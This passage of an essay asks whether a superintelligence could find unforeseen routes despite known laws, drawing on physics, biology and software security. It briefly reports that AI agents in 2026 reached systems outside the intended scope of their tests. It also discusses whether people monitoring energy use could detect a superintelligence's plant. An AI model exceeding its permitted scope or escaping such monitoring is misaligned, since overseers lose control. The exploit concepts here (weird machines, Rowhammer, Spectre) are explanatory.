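The physicist Philip Anderson made the classic case for distinguishing between knowing laws and knowing their consequences in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that people could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, which scientists have to discover by studying the collections themselves. For example, physicists had known the quantum laws that govern electrons for about sixty years when, in 1986,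 experimenters found ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Physicists still do not agree on the explanation.

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between the lowest energy it can have and the next lowest. Some materials keep a gap however large the sample, while others have a continuous range of energies just above the lowest. Whether a material has a gap determines much of its behaviour at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no method of calculation, however much computing power it uses, can determine in every case whether there is a gap.

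The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Cubitt and colleagues turned this question into one about the spectral gap:

1. They designed a square grid of particles in which each interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. The state of lowest energy contains the complete history of a computation, and the strengths of the interactions encode the program's input.
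2. A pattern of tiles that never repeats divides the grid into squares of ever larger sizes. A copy of the computation runs along one edge of each square, so larger squares give it more time.
3. Halting costs energy. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds to the cost, and the total grows without limit as the grid expands.
4. The grid also has a simple state with zero energy. If the program halts, the cost leaves this state alone at the bottom, with a gap above it. If the program never halts, there is no gap.

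A general method for finding spectral gaps could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Simulating ever larger samples does not avoid the difficulty, because a material of this kind can look gapless until the sample reaches a certain size, when a gap suddenly appears. No general method can calculate that size from the rules.

The theorem is about infinite grids. For a sample of fixed size, a computer could in principle calculate the gap. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and say they do not know whether the result survives small changes to the interactions. In 2020 Cubitt and others extended it to one-dimensional chains of particles, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that this construction is fragile. The chains divide into segments that each run a copy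 of the computation. Each segment lowers the chain's energy by a tiny amount, which shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If each boundary marker adds even slightly more energy, dividing the chain into long segments no longer lowers its energy, and programs that need a long segment to halt no longer affect the gap. Checking chains up to a fixed length is then enough to determine whether there is a gap. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia say it is unclear whether the two-dimensional result has a similar weakness.

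The theorem supports a version of the enumeration claim but not the discovery claim. It shows that a complete set of rules does not always provide a general method for working out all the consequences. A superintelligence that runs on a computer cannot have the missing method either, though it may solve particular cases that people can't.

### Circuits that used what their designers left out

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer to search, on a real chip, for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which has cells that the user can configure and connect (Thompson, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The circuit had no clock and no external components, so it had no ready-made way to measure time (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021).

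Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A computer generated a set of configurations for a block of 100 cells. It loaded each one into the chip, played the tones and scored how different the output was for each tone. It then made the next set from the best ones, with random changes. After thousands of generations, one configuration produced a clearly different output for each tone.

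The final circuit needed only 37 cells. Five of these could not affect the output through the wiring, but holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They probably influenced their neighbours through some electromagnetic effect. Thompson traced the signal through a tangle of feedback loops but could not say at the time exactly how the circuit worked.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular alternating signal. The search instead produced a circuit that picked up a signal from nearby equipment and passed it on. Its output oscillated, which was what the search rewarded. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), exhaustive testing showed that a long track on the circuit board had acted as an antenna.

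Neither result required a new law of physics. Engineers knew that neighbouring components can disturb one another and that a length of metal can receive radio waves. But digital designers ordinarily treat a cell as a switch that affects other cells only through the wiring, and a track as just a connection. These simplifications let people design circuits with millions of parts, but they leave out most of what the parts can do. The description of the circuit was therefore incomplete, just as McCarthy's puzzle leaves out any mention of a bridge. In Thompson's case, people also did not know all the consequences of the physics they had left out.

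The radio also depended on other equipment in the room. Someone who studied its circuit diagram with a perfect knowledge of physics, but did not know about that equipment, would have had no reason to expect an oscillation. They would have been in much the same position as the householder with the air conditioner's blueprint, except that they lacked a fact about the room rather than a law of physics.

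These experiments are good evidence for the existence claim, and they show that discovery does not always require intelligence. The genetic algorithm had no information about radio, but it could exploit the antenna because it tested physical circuits, so every effect in the laboratory could influence the score. In an abstract on FoAM's *adaptive machines* page, the experimenters argue that only physical systems in the real world can construct new kinds of sensor in this way. A search inside a simulator that omitted radio waves could never have found the radio. An agent that learns about the world only through people's simplified models would likewise miss effects those models omit until it could run its own tests.

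### Detectors that a computer designed

A search run entirely in a simulator can still surprise experts if the simulator contains the relevant physics. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, applied such a search to instruments that measure ripples in space-time. LIGO's existing detectors split a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and compare the returning light.

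Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that there are about 10³⁰ ways to arrange lasers, mirrors and beam splitters on a five-by-five grid, and that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years.

Krenn and colleagues searched for new detector layouts by adjusting numerical settings in a simulation of a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters. A component set to let all the light through is in effect absent, so changing the settings could change the layout. Their program, Urania, improved about a thousand candidates at a time, removed parts that made no difference and used roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time. For comparison, they optimised the settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, for each target. Any improvement over this baseline therefore had to come from a better layout.

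| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These counts add up to 59, although Krenn and colleagues elsewhere give the total as 50. The table gives maximum gains. On average, the best supernova design was only 1.6 times as sensitive as the baseline, and the best merger design 4.1 times. A detector's range grows with its sensitivity, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its range, so the merger design could observe nearly seventy times as many events.

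Krenn and colleagues studied several of the best designs and simplified three until they could explain them. Most of the designs they studied feed laser light into the arms from the far ends and join the arms at a single beam splitter, instead of splitting one beam at the corner. The supernova design bounces light between ten-gram mirrors, which move under the light's pressure and amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new generalisation of the optical spring, a known technique. They call the merger design the most unintuitive of the three, and their simpler version of it is half as sensitive as the original.

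Experts could therefore understand at least some of these surprises after analyzing the designs, which makes the surprises more like the grandmasters' chess lessons than like cases of strong uncontainability. The designs also still exist only in simulation. Heat-driven noise in the simplified versions was unacceptably high at first, so the researchers lengthened some of the light paths. The search could also exploit gaps in the scoring. When the program checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced useless designs that performed well only at those frequencies.

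Krenn and colleagues expect the method to work wherever there is a huge space of possibilities, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. There, a search can find solutions that people have not listed, even if they know every relevant law.

### How a bound can hold without full knowledge

Conservation of energy limits even machines that nobody has imagined. If someone delivers a sealed box and claims it will produce a kilowatt forever with no fuel, we can reject the claim without opening the box.

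Carnot's limit on heat engines is a subtler example. An engine that takes heat from a hot source and releases waste heat to colder surroundings can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of surroundings ÷ temperature of source)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. If the source is at 800 K and the surroundings are at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/800, or 62.5 per cent. No engine running between these temperatures can get more than 62.5 joules of work from 100 joules of heat.

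To see why, suppose a secret engine gets 70 joules of work from 100 joules of heat and releases the other 30 as waste heat. An ideal engine run backwards as a heat pump can use 62.5 of the 70 joules to take 37.5 joules of heat from the surroundings and return 100 joules to the source, which is then exactly as it was. The surroundings have lost 37.5 joules and gained 30, and 7.5 joules of work are left over. Together, the two machines have turned heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The argument doesn't depend on how the secret engine works, so it applies equally to one that a superintelligence designs.

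Sadi Carnot argued in a work published in 1824 that no heat engine can be more efficient than an ideal one working between the same temperatures. He was right, even though he still mistakenly treated heat as an indestructible fluid.

But a bound applies only to the processes it describes. Fuel cells turn chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat, so Carnot's formula for heat engines does not limit them, though conservation of energy and the second law still do. Anyone who relies on a bound has to check that it applies to the goal itself, not just to the usual way of reaching it.

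Yudkowsky's own example of a well-supported bound has a similar condition. He accepts that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. We have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely, and we know how they arise from the behaviour of atoms and electrons. Turning lead into gold means reducing the number of protons in the nucleus from 82 to 79. Chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around a nucleus, at energies of a few electronvolts, while changing the nucleus typically takes millions. The bound does not apply outside chemistry, and physicists have used particle accelerators to turn minute quantities of lead into gold.

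### The silence of the sky

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such an old and enormous universe. Arbital uses it as weak evidence about what the most powerful possible agents can do. If some undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light to places the traveller had never visited, civilisations could have reached us from a much larger region, and their absence would be harder to explain.

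With invented numbers, suppose a person gives such travel a probability of 10 per cent. She thinks that the chance of seeing no visitors is 0.9 if it is impossible and 0.3 if it is possible. Having seen none, she should lower her 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036

The evidence is weak because the 0.3 is so uncertain. Someone who believes that we are alone expects no visitors in either case, and so learns nothing from their absence. The argument also bears only on abilities whose effects would be visible from far away. We can infer very little from the empty sky about whether there is a better catalyst or a new way to attack a computer.

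### Whether a superintelligence's power stations would look familiar

Some people think physical bounds make a superintelligence's technology broadly foreseeable, and they use energy as their example. An AI system that acts on a large scale will need energy, which must come from the Sun, from the Earth's heat and nuclear fuels, or from the Moon through the tides. Any heat engines it builds must obey Carnot's limit. It will probably move energy around as fuel, electricity or light, through branching networks like our own. They conclude that people will have at least considered whatever it builds, even if it builds fusion plants or superconducting cables.

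The bounds leave limited room for improvement in some places. A good commercial solar panel converts more than a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, so no future panel can deliver five times as much from the same light.

But the bounds do not guarantee that the list of energy sources is complete. In the 1860s, physicists knew about the conservation of energy and Carnot's limit. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the energy sources he knew that the Sun could not have shone for more than a few hundred million years. It has shone for about 4.6 billion years, powered by nuclear fusion, which he did not know about. The argument from energy therefore also depends on something like Carroll's claim that no comparable source remains undiscovered in the conditions where we live. That claim is much better supported now than it would have been in Kelvin's time.

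How informative the conclusion is depends on how broadly we describe what people have considered. People have considered fusion power, but nobody has listed every arrangement of magnets that might contain the fuel. The gravitational-wave detectors are a good test because their physics is also well understood. People had considered detectors that use lasers and mirrors, but not most of Urania's layouts. By the same reasoning, we might correctly predict that a superintelligence would build fusion plants and still be unable to foresee their design.

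For some purposes the broad description is enough. A large industrial plant needs a source of energy and must release waste heat, however it works inside. People who monitor fuel deliveries, power lines and heat could notice such a plant without understanding its design. They would be much less likely to notice a plan that uses hardly more energy than a desktop computer.

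## Biology: missing parts and the need for experiments

Physicists can list the particles and forces that make up everyday matter, but biologists have no comparable list for living things and can't yet explain every part of the simplest cell they have built.

That cell is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. They had reduced its DNA to little more than the genes it needs to grow in a rich laboratory medium. It has 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019) report in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* that in 2016, biologists could not assign a specific function to 149 of these genes, or even a broad functional category to 79 of those.

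The researchers had first tried to design a minimal genome from existing knowledge of each gene, but *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023) recounts that the design did not produce a living cell. They then took a bacterium with 901 genes, disabled genes by inserting pieces of DNA at random, and observed which cells still grew. This showed them which genes mattered, but not why. The bacterium could easily do without 432 genes and could not survive without 240. Losing any of the remaining 229 slowed its growth to some degree.

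This differs from unawareness, because biologists know that the unexplained genes exist but not what they do. But some of these genes turned out to have functions that biologists had overlooked, such as disposing of toxic molecules that a cell makes by mistake.

### How many genes people have explained since

The number of unexplained genes depends on what counts as an explanation. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment*, divide the original 149 into 84 genes whose function was known only in general terms and about 65 whose function was completely unknown. Other researchers later proposed functions for several dozen. Mushegian and colleagues began with 56 that still had no useful description after a 2016 analysis and found leads for 16, leaving 40 without one.

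Mushegian and colleagues compared each protein's sequence, and its shape as predicted by the program AlphaFold, with proteins that biologists already understood. The results are predictions, and different methods sometimes give different ones. Mushegian and colleagues think one protein may be part of a defence against viruses, while an earlier program, PROST, classed it as part of an enzyme that processes methane. Two of the proteins resemble bacterial toxins but appear to have lost the chemical groups that make the toxins work. The cell still needs the genes for both, though one may appear essential because disabling it also disturbs neighbouring genes. They say that only further experiments can settle what these proteins do.

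More thought might also help identify the missing functions. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, argue that biologists can identify many of them by asking, as an engineer would, what a working cell must be able to do. Danchin (2021), in *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells*, adds that an unfamiliar sequence may have a familiar function, since different proteins can do the same job. More than half of the 2026 predictions needed only a comparison of sequences. The genes had not changed since 2016, but the databases had grown and the search methods had improved. Cleverer analysis of those databases might find more, though most of their information about function came from experiments on other organisms.

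### From odd repeats to a tool for editing genes

A 1987 list of ways to change a chosen human gene would not have included CRISPR, which is now one of the most widely used methods. That year, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were reading the DNA beside a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they found five copies of a 29-letter sequence, spaced 32 letters apart. No theory had predicted the repeats, and the group did not know what they were for. Finding them required sequencing methods that were only about ten years old, and the group happened to be reading the right stretch of DNA.

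The next advance came mostly from examining existing data. Francisco Mojica and others found similar repeats in many microbes, and in 2005 three groups reported that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. This suggested that microbes keep pieces of past invaders' DNA as a kind of memory. A more capable reader might have noticed the matches a few years earlier, but not in 1987, when databases held hardly any of the relevant sequences.

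Skilled researchers also drew wrong conclusions from the same kind of data. In 2002 Kira Makarova, Eugene Koonin and colleagues predicted that a group of genes, later found to work with the repeats, repaired DNA. In 2006 they correctly proposed that the genes were part of an immune system, but suggested that it silenced an invader's RNA. Experiments on one such system in 2008 showed that it attacks DNA. A better reasoner could have given each idea a sensible probability, but would still have needed an experiment to choose between them.

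Researchers at the food company Danisco established CRISPR's immune role in 2007. They exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between their CRISPR repeats. Inserting the same pieces in the lab made the bacteria resistant, and removing them ended the resistance.

In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in a test tube that a protein called Cas9 cuts DNA that matches a guide RNA. They could choose where Cas9 cut by changing the guide. To do this, they needed purified Cas9 and had to know about a second RNA that it requires, which Charpentier's group had reported only a year earlier after sequencing the small RNAs in a bacterium.

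A geneticist shown the design in 1987 would have understood it better than the householder would have understood the air conditioner's blueprint, because geneticists already knew that RNA pairs with matching DNA and that some proteins cut DNA. But they could not have told from Cas9's sequence that the protein would work. They would have had to make it and test it.

More intelligence could probably have shortened the 25 years a good deal. For much of that time few people thought the repeats were important, and a more able scientist might have chosen the decisive experiments sooner. But that scientist would still have needed to run them, because in 1987 nobody had the data from which to deduce what Cas9 does.

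Biologists are still finding systems that nobody had listed. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes TIGR, a family of systems that Feng Zhang's team found and that researchers can reprogram to target chosen DNA. IFLScience reports on a bacterial enzyme that builds a strand of DNA using part of its own protein as the template, a role that biologists had thought only DNA and RNA could play. Researchers worked this out from electron microscope images of the molecules. These finds are good evidence for the existence claim in biology.

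### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Many experiments would be unnecessary if a computer could predict how a cell responds to a change in its genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and there are about 200 million possible pairs of them, too many to test. In a typical study, researchers alter one or two genes at a time and measure the activity of thousands of others in single cells. They train a model on some of the alterations and compare its predictions for the rest with the measurements.

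*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) trained a deep-learning model, GEARS, in this way on two sets of experiments, covering 1,543 and 1,092 single-gene changes. GEARS had a lower mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and measured gene activity) than an earlier deep-learning model and two simpler methods. One simpler method assumed that altering a gene changes nothing else, and the other spread the effect along an estimated network of genes.

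Later studies made tougher comparisons. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, and two other deep-learning models. None of the seven did better than deliberately simple methods at predicting how gene activity changes after one or two genes are altered. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, likewise report that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models.

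*Systema* (2025) tested three leading models, including GEARS, on ten datasets and found that two simple methods did about as well. One method averages gene activity over all the altered cells in the training data and predicts that average for every new gene. The other predicts the effect of altering a pair of genes, X and Y, by averaging the results of altering each alone. If a third gene's activity is 10 units when X is altered and 14 when Y is altered, the prediction for altering both is 12. If nobody has measured the effect of altering Y, the method uses the overall average in its place.

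The overall average contains no information about the altered gene, so only matching that average is little evidence that a model has learned what the gene does. The two simple methods designed for the 2023 study did not include such an average, which helps explain why GEARS beat its rivals then but did not stand out later.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) reports that several newer comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The right measure depends on the use. A researcher who wants the ten genes that respond most strongly may not care about the average error over thousands. A model can also be useful without replacing laboratory experiments. In *A graph-based learning approach to predict the effects of gene perturbations*, Jin, Sverchkov and colleagues (2026) propose using predictions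 to decide which genes to alter next.

These results are evidence about particular models and the data collected for them, so they do not establish a limit on what a more intelligent system could infer from the same measurements. But like the investment models that failed to beat equal shares, they show that a more elaborate method can gain nothing when the data contain too little of the information it needs.

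### Claude and the disputed enzyme system

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) offers evidence on the other side. It claims that the AI company's model Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists told Claude to look for unusual examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 systems for a closer look and narrowed these to 20. In one of the 20, a copy of Claude noticed a long row of repeated DNA beside the gene for the enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.

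In the Anthropic preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART. It occurs in very large viruses that infect bacteria, and each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long. Session records show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with the usual search programs, which sort sequences by features that people chose beforehand and so miss any oddity outside them. This is relevant to unlisted routes because Claude's search did not depend on anyone having listed this kind of repeat.

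Less of the discovery was new than the headlines suggested. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that the new claim concerns the repeats and a neighbouring protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that a Stanford University team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

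Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a report from the New York Times, says that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the group's work. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had used Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He fears that Anthropic used these drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations,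 and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. The session records show what Claude did with the DNA it examined, but not everything it had learned in training. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the case provides little evidence about unaided discovery. If they did not, Claude independently found a system that a specialist group had been studying for years, though the system was unlisted only for people who had not heard of that group's work.

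On either account, the data already contained a pattern that few people had noticed, and Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. The case therefore supports the view that AI systems can find missing parts in existing data. However, finding a part does not by itself reveal a route that uses it. Measurements indicate that the repeats produce a set of separate RNAs, and Anthropic suggests that the system might be programmable, but nobody yet knows what it does. In this respect, ART is closer to CRISPR before 2005 than to the tool CRISPR had become by 2012. Human scientists carry out all the laboratory work.

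### How far calculation can replace the laboratory

Cells obey the known laws of physics, so in principle someone with a complete description of a cell could calculate what it will do. A simulation that follows every atom typically advances in steps of about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. JCVI-syn3.0 takes about three hours to divide, which is 10,800 seconds:

10,800 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ steps

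A computer that completed a million steps a second would need about 170,000 years to simulate one cell division. It would also need the starting positions of all the atoms, which nobody can measure.

A superintelligence would presumably use a coarser model that ignores most of the atoms. But to build one, it would still need to know what each part does and how fast, and this is unknown for dozens of this cell's genes.

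Those who expect calculation to replace most experiments can point to AlphaFold. Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years in a laboratory, and the program now predicts many shapes well in minutes. It learned regularities from well over 100,000 structures that people had already determined, rather than simulating every atom. Other large datasets may contain regularities that people have missed, and a more capable agent might find them much sooner than we would. It might also choose better experiments and run many of them at once.

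Sceptics can reply that AlphaFold succeeded because decades of experiments had measured protein structures, which are what it predicts. No comparable collection of measurements exists for a protein with no known relatives and an unknown function. One of the unexplained proteins in JCVI-syn3.0 has a predicted shape roughly like a cupped palm, and Mushegian and colleagues found nothing similar in any public database. They could not work out what the protein does from its likely shape.

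Intelligence can therefore replace an experiment when existing data distinguish the possible answers, even if no one has noticed. Otherwise somebody has to make a new measurement, and the time this takes depends partly on the organisms being studied. A culture started from a single JCVI-syn3.0 cell needs 30 doublings to reach a billion cells, which takes almost four days regardless of the experimenter's intelligence. Running a thousand cultures in parallel produces more results but doesn't make any of them arrive sooner.

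Results take longer in medicine. To test the first approved CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, doctors counted the patients who went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. No agent could have observed that result in a month, but an agent might have predicted it if it had found a reliable early sign in the blood.

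## Software: rules that people wrote and still do not know

People wrote every instruction in the operating system OpenBSD and published the code for anyone to read. Its developers put security ahead of almost everything else. Even so, a flaw that let a stranger crash a machine running it over a network stayed in the code for 27 years, until an AI model found it in 2026.

People can write all the rules and still not know what can happen. The code may differ from what they intended, they may not have worked out its consequences, and the computer running it may not behave as they assume.

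### From intention to code

A bank's program might move money by subtracting an amount from one account and adding it to another. If the programmer forgets to require a positive amount, a customer who sends a neighbour minus £50 gains £50. The program has followed its instructions, but they leave out a rule that everyone at the bank took for granted.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call mistakes of this kind logic bugs. In a logic bug, the code doesn't do what its specification or security model requires. Automatic tools have trouble finding these bugs because the program never does anything that is always wrong, such as reading memory it hasn't reserved. A reviewer has to know what the code is for to recognise the mistake.

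The same gap appears in the settings of computer systems, which may allow more than their owners meant. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's two-week test of whether AI models could find such errors in its own cloud systems. AI laboratories also reported in 2026 that agents had reached systems outside the intended scope of their tests.

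### From code to consequences

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune 30 music players froze worldwide. The player worked out the date from a count of days, subtracting one year's worth at a time until 365 or fewer were left. For a leap year it subtracted 366, but only if more than 366 were left. On the last day of 2008, exactly 366 were left, so the program neither subtracted a year nor stopped, and it repeated the same test until the battery ran out.

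The programmer's intention was clear and the faulty code was only a few lines long, but nobody had worked out what it would do on that day. Large programs have far more special cases than anyone can follow by hand, so a tool that could answer questions about any program's behaviour would be very useful.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such tool can exist. His theorem concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

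To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever opens a valve. For any program P that doesn't control the valve, we could write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

The theorem still leaves people a good deal of room:

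- They can prove that a particular program never opens the valve.
- They can build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to run any program it cannot clear. They will then reject some harmless programs.
- They can write in a restricted language in which every program stops.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A checker could in principle go through every state of a program that uses one kilobyte of memory. But a kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which can be set in 2⁸¹⁹² ways, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the number of states, as it is in chess.

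An attacker doesn't need a general method, because a single flaw in a single program may be enough.

### States that nobody designed

A toy example shows how much a small flaw can allow. A lift serves floors 0 to 8. Its controller stores the current floor as a number and has a numbered slot for each floor, containing a command such as "open the front doors". When someone presses a button, the controller changes the number and carries out the command in the matching slot.

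The Up button adds 1 unless the number is 8, and the Express button adds 2 unless the number is 8. The programmer tested Express from the ground floor, where it gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then stops. A passenger who presses Up once and then Express four times gets 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

The controller has a slot 9 even though the building has no floor 9. The slots above 8 hold commands for engineers: slot 9 tests the alarm, slot 10 turns off the lights and slot 11 unlocks the machine room. The rule that should stop the count at the top checks only for the number 8, so it no longer has any effect.

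| Button | On floors 0 to 8 | Once the number has passed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Goes up one floor | Carries out the next command |
| Express | Goes up two floors | Skips a command and carries out the one after it |
| Down | Goes down one floor | Carries out the previous command |

The passenger hasn't changed the code, but her buttons now work as instructions, and a sequence of presses is a short program for a computer that nobody designed. For instance, pressing Express at 9 unlocks the machine room without turning off the lights.

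Security researchers call this accidental computer a weird machine. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues describe finding and programming weird machines inside a target as a craft that hackers developed, and urge theorists of computation to study it. *What are Weird Machines?* traces the history of the term.

Thomas Dullien described the idea more formally in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016). He starts from the machine the programmer has in mind, which has a limited set of states, such as the lift's nine floors. The programmer writes software that makes a general-purpose computer imitate this machine. The computer has vastly more states than the design needs, and most of them, called weird states, correspond to nothing in the design. A flaw lets the computer move from an intended state to a weird one. The ordinary code keeps running, but it now changes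 the state in ways nobody planned, and whoever supplies the inputs can steer those changes.

The programmer never thought of the lift as having more than nine states. She was not ignorant of any rule, since she could have found slot 9 by reading her own code.

Weird states don't always help an attacker. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* argues that people can design some software so that an attacker gains no advantage even by corrupting its memory once. The argument does not cover side channels, which are physical effects, such as response time, that reveal information.

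### From code to hardware

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a memory cell can change its value without a program writing to it, which programmers assume cannot happen. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in tightly packed rows. Reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession can disturb the charge in the next row and change bits that the program never accessed. The researchers found this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 Dullien and Mark Seaborn, both at Google, showed that a program could use it to take full control of a computer.

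Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, breaks a different assumption. For more than twenty years before that, fast processors had guessed which instructions would come next and started on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Programmers had assumed that it left none. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own requests for memory, and can recover secrets that the first program's code never reveals.

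As with the evolved circuits, engineers already knew the physics behind both effects, but programmers worked from a description that left it out. A proof that a program keeps a secret applies to a model of the computer. If the model omits electric charge and timing, the proof does not cover leaks through either.

### What proofs about software exclude

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else on the machine). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof, about 200,000 lines long, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof exposed another 144.

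The kernel proof, like the proof that checkers is a draw, covers every opponent without listing what they might try. It shows that the kernel's C code will not write outside the memory set aside for it, whatever input it receives, so an attacker cannot use such a write to start a weird machine.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions) all work correctly. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data. They still do not rule out leaks through timing, or a chip that flips bits by itself. The specification might also allow something its users would not want, and the programs running on the kernel may have their own flaws.

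In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that their developers had proved correct. They traced the bugs to false assumptions, mostly at the points where proved code met unproved code.

The one-time pad offers an even stronger guarantee. In this cipher, the sender adds a secret key to the message letter by letter, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. The key must be completely random, as long as the message, and never used again. Suppose a spy intercepts XMCKLQ. The message is ATTACK if the key was XTJKJG, but DEFEND if it was UIXGYN. Each of the 308,915,776 possible six-letter messages fits exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely.

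If *n* is the number of letters, the probability of seeing a given ciphertext is therefore the same for every message:

P(ciphertext | message) = 1/26ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis does not change their probabilities. A spy who thought ATTACK was 70 per cent likely before intercepting such a message should still think so afterwards. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. The result holds regardless of the spy's intelligence or computing power, whereas some ciphers are secure only as long as nobody has found a quick way to factor large numbers.

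The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. During the 1940s, Soviet officials used some pages of key twice. Subtracting one encrypted message from another that used the same page cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two originals, which codebreakers can often separate. American and British codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The pad also doesn't hide a message's existence or length, and it can't prevent someone from bribing the clerk who holds the key.

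### What AI systems found in old code

Few programs have proofs like seL4's, and most programs contain flaws that nobody has found. Software also meets several of the conditions for discovery that physics and biology often do not. An agent can read the code, run the program thousands of times in isolation and learn within seconds whether an idea worked. Many programs also accept input from strangers, so an agent can often trigger a flaw.

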